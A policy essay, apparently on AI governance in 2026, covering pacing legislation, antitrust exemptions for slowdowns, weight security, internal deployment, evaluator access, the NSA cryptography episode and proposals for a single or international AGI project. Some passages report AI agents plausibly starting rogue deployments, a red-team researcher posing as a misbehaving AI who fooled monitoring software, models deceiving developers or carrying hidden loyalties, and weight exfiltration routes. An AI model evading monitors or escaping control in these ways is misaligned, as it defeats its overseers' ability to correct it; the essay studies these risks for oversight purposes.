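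The same day, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would assess the risks of their internal models as well as those on sale. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do, and developers would have to wait before using a new model to help build the next one. A government agency could block a model's release or a training run if its safeguards were inadequate for its abilities. Parekh calls this close to a "license to train". In September Amodei had also considered limits on companies' computing power for research, but he now preferred limits tied to what a model can do, because they reward a company for making its models safer.

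Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new frontier model to improve the next, and Anthropic immediately adopted a 14-day wait. It also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading. One morning's trading is poor evidence, but it suggests that investors did not expect the delay to ruin the company.

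The proposal weakens Karpf's charge that Amodei favours only rules that help Anthropic. Limits tied to a model's abilities affect the leading companies first, and Anthropic is one of them. But the limits might also protect Anthropic's lead if it has the staff to prove its safeguards adequate and a smaller rival does not.

### Permission for rivals to slow down together

A company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that does not. Suppose two companies each expect half of a $100 billion market. If only one delays its next model by three months, it may end up with 30%, which is $20 billion less than it expected. If both delay, each keeps its half. An article in Just Security calls this a collective-action problem and argues that fear of antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between competitors, is a central reason AI companies do not cooperate more on safety.

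The example also shows why such agreements raise antitrust concerns. Each company would like its rival to stop forcing it to spend billions on the next model, whether or not that model is dangerous. Customers would wait longer for new models and perhaps pay more for existing ones. Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way for developers to gain time without losing their commercial position, which is also what companies want from a cartel.

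The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would allow some of these agreements. It covers agreements to delay or limit the training, release or use of AI, although a July press release from the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026) presents it as a narrow measure that lets American companies share information about threats and defend themselves against China. The risks that could justify an agreement include weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in ways that could lead to any of these.

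Companies would have to send written notice to the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division before starting a slowdown. The notice would have to describe the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, but the companies would not need approval or have to wait for a reply. If someone challenged the agreement in court, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that reducing the risk was the agreement's "exclusive purpose". The bill defines this as meaning that no more than an insubstantial part of the action served any other purpose. The attorney general could also seek an injunction against a slowdown that was likely to increase the overall risk.

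The burden of proof is a serious safeguard, since a company that slowed down partly to save money could lose its protection. But other parts of the bill make such a motive hard to discover. The government must keep the notices from the public and may use them only to decide whether to seek an injunction. A customer or a smaller competitor could still sue, but might not know that an agreement existed. The bill also sets no time limit on a slowdown.

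The bill's explicit ban on price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts refers only to the clause on sharing information, not the clause on slowdowns. The "exclusive purpose" test should still rule out outright price-fixing, but it is less clear whether it would rule out boycotts, because the slowdown clause lets companies jointly limit the "use" of AI. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to keep their best hacking models from the same kinds of customer, someone rejected by one company could no longer turn to the others.

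In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and argue for structured safety talks instead. Karpf wants government enforcement with heavy fines, and cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could already do much more to hold the industry liable for harm. Someone who accepted the exemption in principle could still ask Congress to publish the notices once the danger had passed, set an expiry date, and extend the ban on price-fixing and boycotts to slowdowns. None of these changes would stop companies from delaying a dangerous model.

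The exemption would also have limited reach. Companies outside the agreement would not have to slow down, and if they caught up, its members would have to abandon it or ask the government to slow everyone. An American law would not protect the members from European competition law either. The European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and the only safe harbour it has since created for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability, as Constantin explains.

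### Limits on the government's power to punish

An agency that can stop a slowdown, a release or a training run can also use that power against a company for other reasons. Londoño (2026) argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's ability to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts constitutionally protected speech at risk. Londoño writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that is usually sceptical of regulation, but people who want much stricter AI rules also have reason to be concerned. The Banks-Schiff bill, for instance, would let an attorney general appointed by the president seek to block one company's slowdown and ignore another's.

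The danger is greater with AI than with aircraft because a chatbot's product is largely speech. In July 2025 Trump signed an order on "woke AI" that set conditions on the political slant of models federal agencies buy. A company that disliked the conditions could give up its government customers. If an agency could impose similar conditions before allowing a model's release, the company would have to accept them or give up all its customers.

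In his November plan, Amodei asks for a defined administrative process, so that the agency does not make arbitrary or secretive decisions. He also wants federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states can exceed, and people harmed by AI to keep their right to sue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both. Lawsuits are a useful check because judges and juries decide them, whether or not federal officials favour the company. But they usually come after the harm, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe.

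A careful process takes time, but a government that discovers a model helping people to make a pathogen may have only hours. Congress could let an agency impose an emergency block that lapses after, say, 14 days unless the agency publishes its evidence and a court agrees to an extension. The agency could then act quickly without leaving a company in indefinite uncertainty. Democrats will control both houses from January and their senators are preparing an AI bill, but it will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to become law.

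## Secrecy against theft and misuse, and what it hides from overseers

An agency can block a dangerous model only if it knows the model exists, and for weeks or months before a release, often only the developer knows. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. Some of this secrecy protects the public, because criminals and hostile governments cannot easily steal a model they have not heard of. The secrecy also leaves regulators and outside scientists unaware of what the model can do and who is using it.

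### What developers keep secret, and why

Model weights are the most dangerous thing for a developer to lose, because whoever copies them has the whole model. A company's classifiers run on its own servers, so a thief would not be constrained by them. Other safeguards are built into the weights, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could remove these and distribute an unrestricted model at scale. The developer could not recall it. Guarding the weights therefore lowers the risk of misuse and preserves the developer's lead over rivals.

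Training methods are hard to guard because an engineer can memorize one and leave with it. A stolen method could save a rival a lot of computing power. Keeping methods secret mostly protects the company's business. It makes the public safer only if the rivals it holds back are less careful than the company.

Developers also withhold findings that would help attackers. If an attack works on a system in use, publishing it early gives attackers a chance to use it before anyone has a replacement. In July 2026 Anthropic did publish two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview, one on a digital signature scheme called HAWK and one on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither affected any system in use.

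Finally, companies keep quiet about unreleased models because they want time to test them and do not want to tell competitors which abilities are now possible.

### Security levels for model weights

In 2024 researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, defined five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*. The table follows the short definitions in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

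| Level | Attackers it is likely to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Most professionals making moderate-effort or untargeted attacks |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Plausibly, most top-priority operations by the best of those institutions |

Moving from SL3 to SL4 partly means slowing a thief down. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Over a connection carrying one gigabit a second, a thief could copy it in a little over two hours. If the thief can only smuggle data out inside the model's ordinary answers, at a megabit a second, copying it would take about three months, and by then the company may have noticed the theft or replaced the model.

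The top security level would make AI companies more closed to outsiders. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) draws on American rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, which evaluators and journalists cannot freely enter, and for enclosures that block radio signals.

Few companies are close to that. Some developers have committed to protecting their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Securing buildings and hardware supply chains would probably take years. The same report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That is mildly reassuring, but a skilled thief may go undetected, and victims have reasons not to disclose a theft.

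Tight security also guards against the model itself. In February and March 2026 the evaluator METR examined the best internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it very robust. The same limits on outgoing data that hinder a spy would also hinder an agent trying to copy itself elsewhere. Weight security is therefore one of the few measures that reduce the risks of theft, misuse and misalignment together.

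### Stronger models behind closed doors

Internal deployment means that a company makes an AI system available only to its own staff. This internal version may be more dangerous than the one customers later get. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. An internal system may also be able to read private code, change experimental code and start training runs. An employee with the right permissions could redirect it towards a harmful goal, either deliberately or through a badly written instruction.

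Outsiders usually learn about a commercial model's faults from customers, researchers, journalists and competitors. None of these groups watch a model used only inside a company, yet its effects reach beyond the company because companies use their best models to build the next ones. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and Pistillo (2025) expect the most advanced systems to appear first inside the companies that make them. They worry that AI systems could covertly pursue their own goals and that companies could gather power without outsiders noticing.

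Even a careful outside review can miss the model that matters most. In spring 2026 METR reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on automating AI research. The conclusions in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cover Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but not Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had been using internally for about two months by late April.

Anthropic has since told the public more about this than the law requires. In August it published test results for an unreleased system it called only Model 2. On a test of how well models could replace the company's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic's report described the situation on July 15, about a month earlier. Readers could learn that a model better at research existed, but not why Anthropic was holding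 it back. Mowshowitz could think of several good reasons, including that Model 2 might have been too dangerous to release.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but recovering them from the product may be infeasible. A better way of solving such a problem weakens every system that depends on that problem being hard. Nobody can patch the mathematics like a software flaw, so users have to switch to a different kind of encryption.

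From the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the US government that their models were making much faster progress on this mathematics than expected. According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The NSA, whose work includes breaking foreign codes, was alarmed. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work.

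The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to halt their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, notes that the NSA and the companies had neither confirmed nor denied this. The day before the Times report, the NSA had urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers.

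Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) answered with a joint statement on December 5. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the new post-quantum standards were unaffected. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery, and they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

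The statement announced no pause and warned that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries. Within two days, Reuters cited two anonymous sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request. One source dated Anthropic's pause to October, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). VandeHei thought it unclear whether every company had complied. These accounts can all be true, since the companies never denied pausing, but readers would not have guessed there was a pause from the statement alone.

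The companies relied on an argument that the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, had published. Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that researchers should be cautious about disclosure but should not slow discovery. They should hold back a finding that threatens systems in use while others assess it and prepare a defence. But people trust a cipher because experts have spent years trying and failing to break it, and hostile experts will keep looking for weaknesses even if friendly ones stop. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, though the argument does not depend on it.

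The discovery itself is good evidence for this view, because two rival companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that a third could. The best reply is that a third company would need a model as strong as theirs, and few have one. Some estimates put Chinese models about 90 days behind, according to one of Reuters' sources. But three months is too short for everyone to change their encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need until the first half of 2027, and many hospitals and local governments will take longer.

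A pause also gives more power to the agency that asked for it. The NSA is considering a requirement that it get the first look at any significant AI-assisted finding in code-breaking. It could use what it learned to spy as well as to protect, as it could with early access to new models, and it has kept such knowledge secret before. It reportedly used one flaw in Windows for more than five years and told Microsoft only after thieves had taken the tool that exploited it. In May 2017 criminals used the stolen tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England.

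Another idea is to require people in the AI industry to hold American security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, which could cut foreign cryptographers off from their own results. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Altman was more willing to defer to the government, saying it had correctly decided that it should settle "who sees what when".

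Withholding the attack itself is easy to justify, because defenders need to know which system to switch to, not how the old one fails. The silence about which systems are affected did more harm. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, describes the alarmed speculation that followed, including fears that banks were days or weeks from disaster. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. The secrecy in the months before December is even harder to assess, because a few officials and companies knew of the danger while everyone else went on sending messages that an eavesdropper could record and perhaps read later.

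### Kokotajlo's case against training AGI in secret

The cryptography secret concerned a single ability. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published in April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had argued that the same kind of secrecy about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, would be far worse. He expects the first company to build AGI to keep it secret for months by default. Only leaders, security staff and a few isolated teams would know how capable it was, while the company used it to automate its own research and build stronger systems.

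Kokotajlo thinks this raises the risk of losing control because very few people would be able to notice a mistake. The safety researchers inside the isolated group would be rushed, and they would be working for the leaders whose plans they might have to oppose. Academics and rival companies' safety teams could not check their reasoning because they would not know about the work.

Secrecy also concentrates power. The leaders would command an enormous workforce of capable AI systems, and legislators, courts and the public could not object to uses they had never heard about. Kokotajlo wants companies to tell the public what their systems can do and how they are trying to make those systems safe.

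Defenders of secrecy reply that a responsible company with a six-month lead can spend some of that time on safety testing. If a rival steals the weights, the company loses both its lead and its reason to go slowly. The thief may be a government with no free press, no independent courts and no interest in the safeguards. A project can also relax its secrecy later, but it can't undo a theft. This argument is convincing for weights and training methods.

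But it does not apply to most of what Kokotajlo is asking for. A company can reveal that it has an AI system able to replace its researchers without giving anyone the system. Secrecy and openness do conflict over safety evidence, because outside scientists need to know a good deal about a training method to judge whether it has produced an honest model, and a rival could use the same information. An announcement may also spur rivals to hurry. These are real drawbacks, but a company racing ahead with a system whose goals only a dozen people have examined seems the greater danger.

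### Evaluators inside the company

Overseers can examine a model without giving thieves access to it by testing it on the company's equipment and terms. How much they learn depends on what the company lets them do. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the company tells them | Suggested use |
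|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send questions and read the answers | Very little | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also see some of its internal workings | A substantial amount | Large gains in ability |
| AL3 | See all its internal workings and retrain it | Nearly everything relevant | Leaps in ability, or when the result decides a release |

Evaluators have mostly worked near the bottom of this scale. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that access to frontier models is often limited to questions and answers and depends on the developer's discretion. Evaluators also have little time. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a nonprofit evaluator, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator who can only ask questions may miss an ability that the model has but does not show.

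More access creates more ways for information to leak. Someone allowed to retrain a model learns how to defeat its safeguards, and an evaluator who works for several companies may carry ideas between them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with measures other industries already use, such as on-site reading rooms, screened staff, logs of every file opened and accounts that expire.

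Someone working inside an AI developer can learn things about its safeguards that questioning a public chatbot would not reveal. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. Monitors reading the researcher's private notes would have caught the plan almost immediately, which matters because developers can often read their models' written reasoning.

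METR's wider study of four companies also shows the limits of voluntary access. The companies gave METR their best internal models and could not veto the final report, an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any of them could have dropped out silently before approving the use of its information. They could also remove details, and METR disclosed the removals only if it thought they affected its conclusions. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not central, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies. Readers cannot know what was left out.

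### Cleared inspectors

Inspectors with legal powers would not depend on the company's goodwill. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data, and Kwon and Casper contrast this with AI rules, which require little before a model is released. An AI inspector with a security clearance could see an unreleased model, the list of people allowed to instruct it and the record of what they asked it to do.

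Each new person does add some risk of a leak. Suppose everyone who knows a secret has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a given year. If 200 employees know it, the chance of a leak is about 18%, and ten inspectors raise that to 19%. If the company has cut access to 20 people, the same ten inspectors raise the chance from 2% to 3%. The increase is about one percentage point either way, but it will matter more to the more secretive company, because its risk has gone up by half. Inspectors who can use a model but not copy its weights add less risk.

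The larger problem is that the public cannot check the inspectors' work. The United States may already have a version of this system. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than people realise, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to a "secret regulatory regime", and approves of how officials handled the encryption scare. Those decisions may have been right, but outsiders cannot tell whether officials stopped a model because it was dangerous or because the company had annoyed someone. The June export order had already raised that question in public.

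Clearances can also weaken an inspector's independence, since the executive branch grants and withdraws them. In 2025 Trump revoked the clearances of Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and other political opponents. Inspectors would be harder to silence if they reported to Congress as well as the president, and if the president had to give a reason for dismissing them. But if their reports were classified, voters would still have to rely on a few committee members.

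### Whistleblowers

Employees can report what a company has chosen not to show its evaluators, but speaking freely can cost them money. In 2024, Kokotajlo refused to sign an exit agreement that barred him from criticising OpenAI, although he expected to lose his shares by refusing. OpenAI later released former employees from such terms.

California's SB 53 forbids large developers to punish certain employees for reporting serious dangers. It also requires an anonymous reporting channel inside the company, with monthly updates on what the company has done about each report. The protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers a secret project may not be covered. The law protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with power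 to act, but not reports to the press. New York's RAISE Act has no equivalent, according to Kwon and Casper.

Whistleblowing is least effective when secrecy is tightest. If only a dozen people know about a model, the company can easily guess which of them talked, and each of them was probably chosen for loyalty. As AI agents take over more of the work, there are also fewer people to notice problems. Employees can report only what they understand, so if a model deceives its developers, none of them will know to report it.

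### Disclosing abilities without the recipe

A company could reveal that a model exists, what it can do and how it performed on safety tests, while keeping its weights and training methods secret. Anthropic's disclosure of Model 2 came close to this. California's law goes part of the way by requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks and send the state a confidential quarterly summary of the risks from their internal use of AI. Some of these duties apply only when a company uses a model "extensively" internally, a term the law does not define.

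*California SB 53* (2025) lets companies black out parts of the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Companies must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. A court or investigator could therefore check a suspicious gap later, but nobody checks it at the time, and "trade secrets" could cover much of what an outside scientist would want to know.

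The confidential summaries give the state the company's conclusions without the test data behind them, and the state has no independent way to verify them. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system assessed in January and then retrained daily through February. Each change may be too small to report, but together they produce a very different system by March. Reports of safety incidents reach the state faster but do not reach the public, because they are exempt from California's public records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

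Delayed publication would fix part of this. A developer could publish digital fingerprints of its internal test results, as Anthropic did for unrepaired software flaws in April, and release the full results after, say, six months. Companies that withhold the dates of their discoveries, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in December, could give the dates to a regulator immediately and publish them once the danger had passed.

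A company can publish test scores for everything its best model can do without disclosing who gives the model its orders or which executives may switch off its refusals. Maheshwari and colleagues suggest that reports on internal use should cover the danger from insiders, and that most of this part should go only to regulators. That is sensible, since a public list of people with such access would help spies. But an official colluding with those executives would then be among the few people able to see the list.

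## One shared AI project, and who would decide for it

Inspectors and whistleblowers may make AI companies easier to oversee, but several companies would still be racing to build the most advanced systems. Some people would prefer a single project, run by one government or by several. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a race to AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). A single project would have no domestic rival to race against, but nobody else in the country would have a comparable system to resist it with or catch it cheating.

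Several countries could jointly own the computers for a shared AI project and vote on how to use them. This might give the safety of a monopoly without putting one person in charge. Whether it would work depends on who votes, who runs the computers and who can leave.

### The case for having only one

Rendall and colleagues argue that building AGI carelessly is faster and easier than building it safely, so whoever skips the safety work has an advantage in a race. A sole developer that caught its newest model deceiving its testers could pause development while it investigated, and would not need an antitrust exemption to do so.

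A single project may also be easier to guard. When several companies have leading models, a thief only needs to steal from the least protected one. Suppose five companies each face an independent 10% chance of a successful theft in a given year. The chance that at least one of them loses its weights is about 41%. A merged project would attract more determined thieves, but even if that raised its risk to 25%, theft would be less likely than with five companies.

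Forethought, an organisation that studies how society might handle the arrival of advanced AI, examined these arguments in a research note, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). In an online discussion of the note under the same title, a critic compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains safe and dangerous ones, with each extra project adding another draw. If each project had an independent 5% chance of producing a system that escaped control, five projects would have a 23% chance of producing at least one. The critic thinks a safe AGI built a few months earlier would give little protection against a dangerous one, because destruction is easier than defence.

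One of the note's contributors replied that a single successful project might be enough to save the rest. If each project has a 40% chance of finding a reliable way to align its systems, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 92%. The benefit depends on whether the successful project shares its method, and the critic doubted that a company would give such valuable work to competitors. The contributor conceded that a single project could become the better option once AI can design world-ending weapons. Both calculations exaggerate the effect of having more projects, because the leading companies train their models in similar ways and would tend to succeed or fail together.

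Spreading AGI widely could be dangerous even if every system did exactly what its user asked. The online essay *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* describes a scenario in which many people have an obedient AGI that can invent weapons and build better AI, and some of them want to do harm. Defenders would need a defense against every new weapon before anyone used it, which the essay describes as unrealistic, so the authorities would have to stop people from developing such weapons. As factories and computers shrink, the authorities would have to watch ever smaller sites, until they were watching nearly everyone. Whoever ran that surveillance would have the concentrated power that wide distribution was supposed to prevent.

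This is a good argument against assuming that spreading AGI also spreads power, but a weaker one for a monopoly, because a monopoly also needs someone to make sure that nobody else is building AGI. Policing a monopoly is the easier job while only a few sites have enough chips. But Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to put superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within reach of widely available hardware. Inspectors enforcing a monopoly would then have to search the same small sites. The essay suggests a possible solution, in which no single party runs the surveillance and publicly verifiable AI systems answer security questions without revealing anything else, but it does not work out the details.

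The essay also estimates a 90% to 99% chance of a good future if one person gains secure control of a superintelligence, arguing that people become kinder when they have nothing to fear. Its author would prefer a pause and admits that no ruler has ever been in that position, so the estimate rests on general psychology and much guesswork. Even if it is right, there is up to a 10% chance of a bad future under a ruler nobody could vote out.

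### Forethought's doubts

Forethought agrees that a single Western project, by which it mostly means an American one, would reduce racing at home, but doubts the gain would be large. Teams inside a project can also compete, and regulation can restrain several companies without merging them. Rivalry also leads companies to look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and try to make safer products if customers can tell the difference. The autumn slowdown of 2026 somewhat supports the idea that companies can restrain themselves without merging, although no law required them to.

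A single project could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. Putting all American chips into it might speed up development, and a longer lead would let the United States pause at the most dangerous stage. However, China might respond by merging its own developers, possibly more efficiently. The American project could become bureaucratic and less inventive, or provoke China to blockade Taiwan to cut off the project's chip supply. Stopping for safety would also be politically harder if the government had justified the merger by the need to beat China. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet seem to be racing towards superintelligence, so an American crash programme might prompt it to start.

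Forethought is also unsure whether a single project would reduce theft. One project has fewer security systems to breach and more money to protect them, but it might invite earlier and heavier attacks. If it grew very large, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies combined. The government could also help several companies meet a high security standard, or force them to. A merger would therefore do more against criminals and small states than against China, which has far greater means and would have a stronger motive after the merger.

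Forethought is confident that a single project would concentrate power and make a coup easier, but is unsure how large the effect would be. Competing companies have the skill and the motive to expose a rival's misconduct, and they sell their best systems because customers would otherwise go elsewhere. A sole project could keep its best system to itself, and would probably work more closely with the White House than any one of several companies could. It could also more easily give its AI a hidden loyalty, meaning a concealed disposition to serve a particular person or group, because fewer outsiders would be able to detect it.

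Good design could reduce these dangers. Many companies could adapt the project's models and sell access to them, and the law could bar the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends specialised internal auditors, a team that estimates the chance of catastrophe independently of the people managing the risk, and a plan for responding to an internal power grab.

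These ideas are sensible, but they depend on the cooperation of the people they are supposed to restrain. A company in a competitive market has to offer customers a good model to stay in business. For a monopoly, such checks would be, in Forethought's words, "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and those who control the monopoly might be able to change the policy.

Forethought's best guess is that centralising AI development is probably bad on balance, because it would greatly concentrate power without much reducing the risk of an AI takeover. It argues more firmly that nobody should be very confident a merger would be good. It also thinks the number of projects matters less than how well the government designs or regulates them. An accountable monopoly might be better than several badly regulated companies, but a monopoly run by a few of the president's friends would be worse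 than several well-regulated companies.

Forethought argues that two AGI developers can share the market and still make money if the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it. This is a reply to people who think the debate is pointless because AGI will become too expensive for more than one developer. A leading developer might also pull away by using its AI to improve itself. To prevent that, a government could require the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best. A government that wanted more control could hire several companies under contract, as it does to buy weapons.

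### What the comparison may have missed

Forethought's conclusion depends heavily on how likely AI is to escape human control. It puts the risk of disaster from misalignment below 10%, lower than many others do, and admits that it has not modelled the trade-off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that merging cuts the chance of an AI takeover by a fifth but, if humans stay in control, doubles the chance that some of them establish a tyranny, from 3% to 6%.

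| Chance of AI takeover with several projects | Chance of takeover or tyranny, several projects | Chance of takeover or tyranny, one project |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.7% | 13.5% |
| 40% | 41.8% | 36.1% |

With these numbers, merging is slightly worse if the risk of takeover starts at 10% and clearly better if it starts at 40%. The two options are equal at about 14%. Someone could therefore accept everything Forethought says about power and still favour a merger.

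Forethought would dispute the assumption that merging cuts the risk of takeover by a fifth, because it expects a merger to intensify the race with China. It acknowledges that this guess could be wrong if China lacks the computing power to compete. China's shortage of good chips makes that plausible, but Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders despite the shortage, so a merger might still push them to race harder.

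Critics also object that Forethought compares the security of one merged project with that of several companies at the same date. By then the merged project may have the better model, and so attract more thieves. But the danger of a theft depends mainly on what the stolen model can do. Suppose a merged project would reach a dangerous ability in 2028 and separate companies would reach it in 2030. The fair comparison is between the project's defences in 2028 and the companies' defences in 2030, because a thief would gain the same ability from either. Having two years less to prepare is also a disadvantage of merging, but it is separate from the security comparison.

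Merging AI projects into one would show that Washington had staked everything on AGI. China might then try harder to steal from the merged project, even if its models were only as capable as those of separate projects. Better security would not stop the people in charge of the project from abusing it. Anyone who favours a merger because they fear AI takeover still needs a way to restrain those people.

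### Three ways to share the decisions

One model for sharing control is Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States and its allies founded it in 1964. The US was far ahead in the technology and began with 60.1% of the votes. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed the support of other members with at least 12.5% of the votes, so the US needed some European support. After 60 days of deadlock, the requirement for some of these decisions fell to 8.5%, the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia. COMSAT, a private American company set up under an act of Congress, ran the system. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

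The United States gave up much of its control over Intelsat under agreements that took effect in 1973, which capped its votes at 40% and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself by 1979. It had promised in 1964 to renegotiate later in return for a quick deal on favourable terms, and it expected its technological lead to shrink. A country whose lead in AI was growing would have less reason to share control, as Forethought acknowledges.

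Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a plan called "Intelsat for AGI" on this history. Its nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four are important to the chip supply. Members would agree to stop training frontier models outside the project. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and the other eight founders 15% between them. The plan reserves 10% for countries that respect the ban and offers the remaining 23% for sale.

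Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have alone. Major decisions, such as which goals to train into the AI or when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), this is meant to give other countries real influence over a few decisions while the United States runs the project day to day, which makes the plan easier for Washington to accept and less likely to be slowed by bureaucracy.

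Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23% and the rules counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, just enough for a two-thirds majority by itself. The only check left would be the requirement that the other founders separately agree, which the draft treaty attached to the plan leaves out. Both gaps would be easy to fix, but an ally that joined to restrain American power would have to notice them before signing.

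The plan may also fail to cover many frontier models. Its draft treaty would require the project's approval for training runs above 10^27 operations. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than a tenth of that, so a company could have built them without approval unless the project had lowered the limit, as the draft allows.

One or more private companies would do the technical work under contract. Half of the project's computing would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The draft treaty has no provision for withdrawal. Under the general law of treaties, a member of such a treaty usually cannot withdraw unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. The draft calls for new, definitive arrangements within five years of the arrival of AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner.

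Forethought tentatively prefers this plan to a purely American project, regulated private companies or a UN-led project. It expects coalition members to demand checks because each will fear being overpowered by the others. The members would then watch the project from inside, but the plan would remove competing developers, as would the Western merger that Forethought distrusted.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, shares control more equally. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites a July 2024 Euractiv report that European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had signaled support for a €100 billion "CERN for AI" proposal. People use that phrase for different designs, but CERN's own rules are a natural starting point. Each member state has one vote on its governing council, however much it pays. CERN's own staff run its machines,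 and a member can leave by giving notice, as Spain did before rejoining in 1983.

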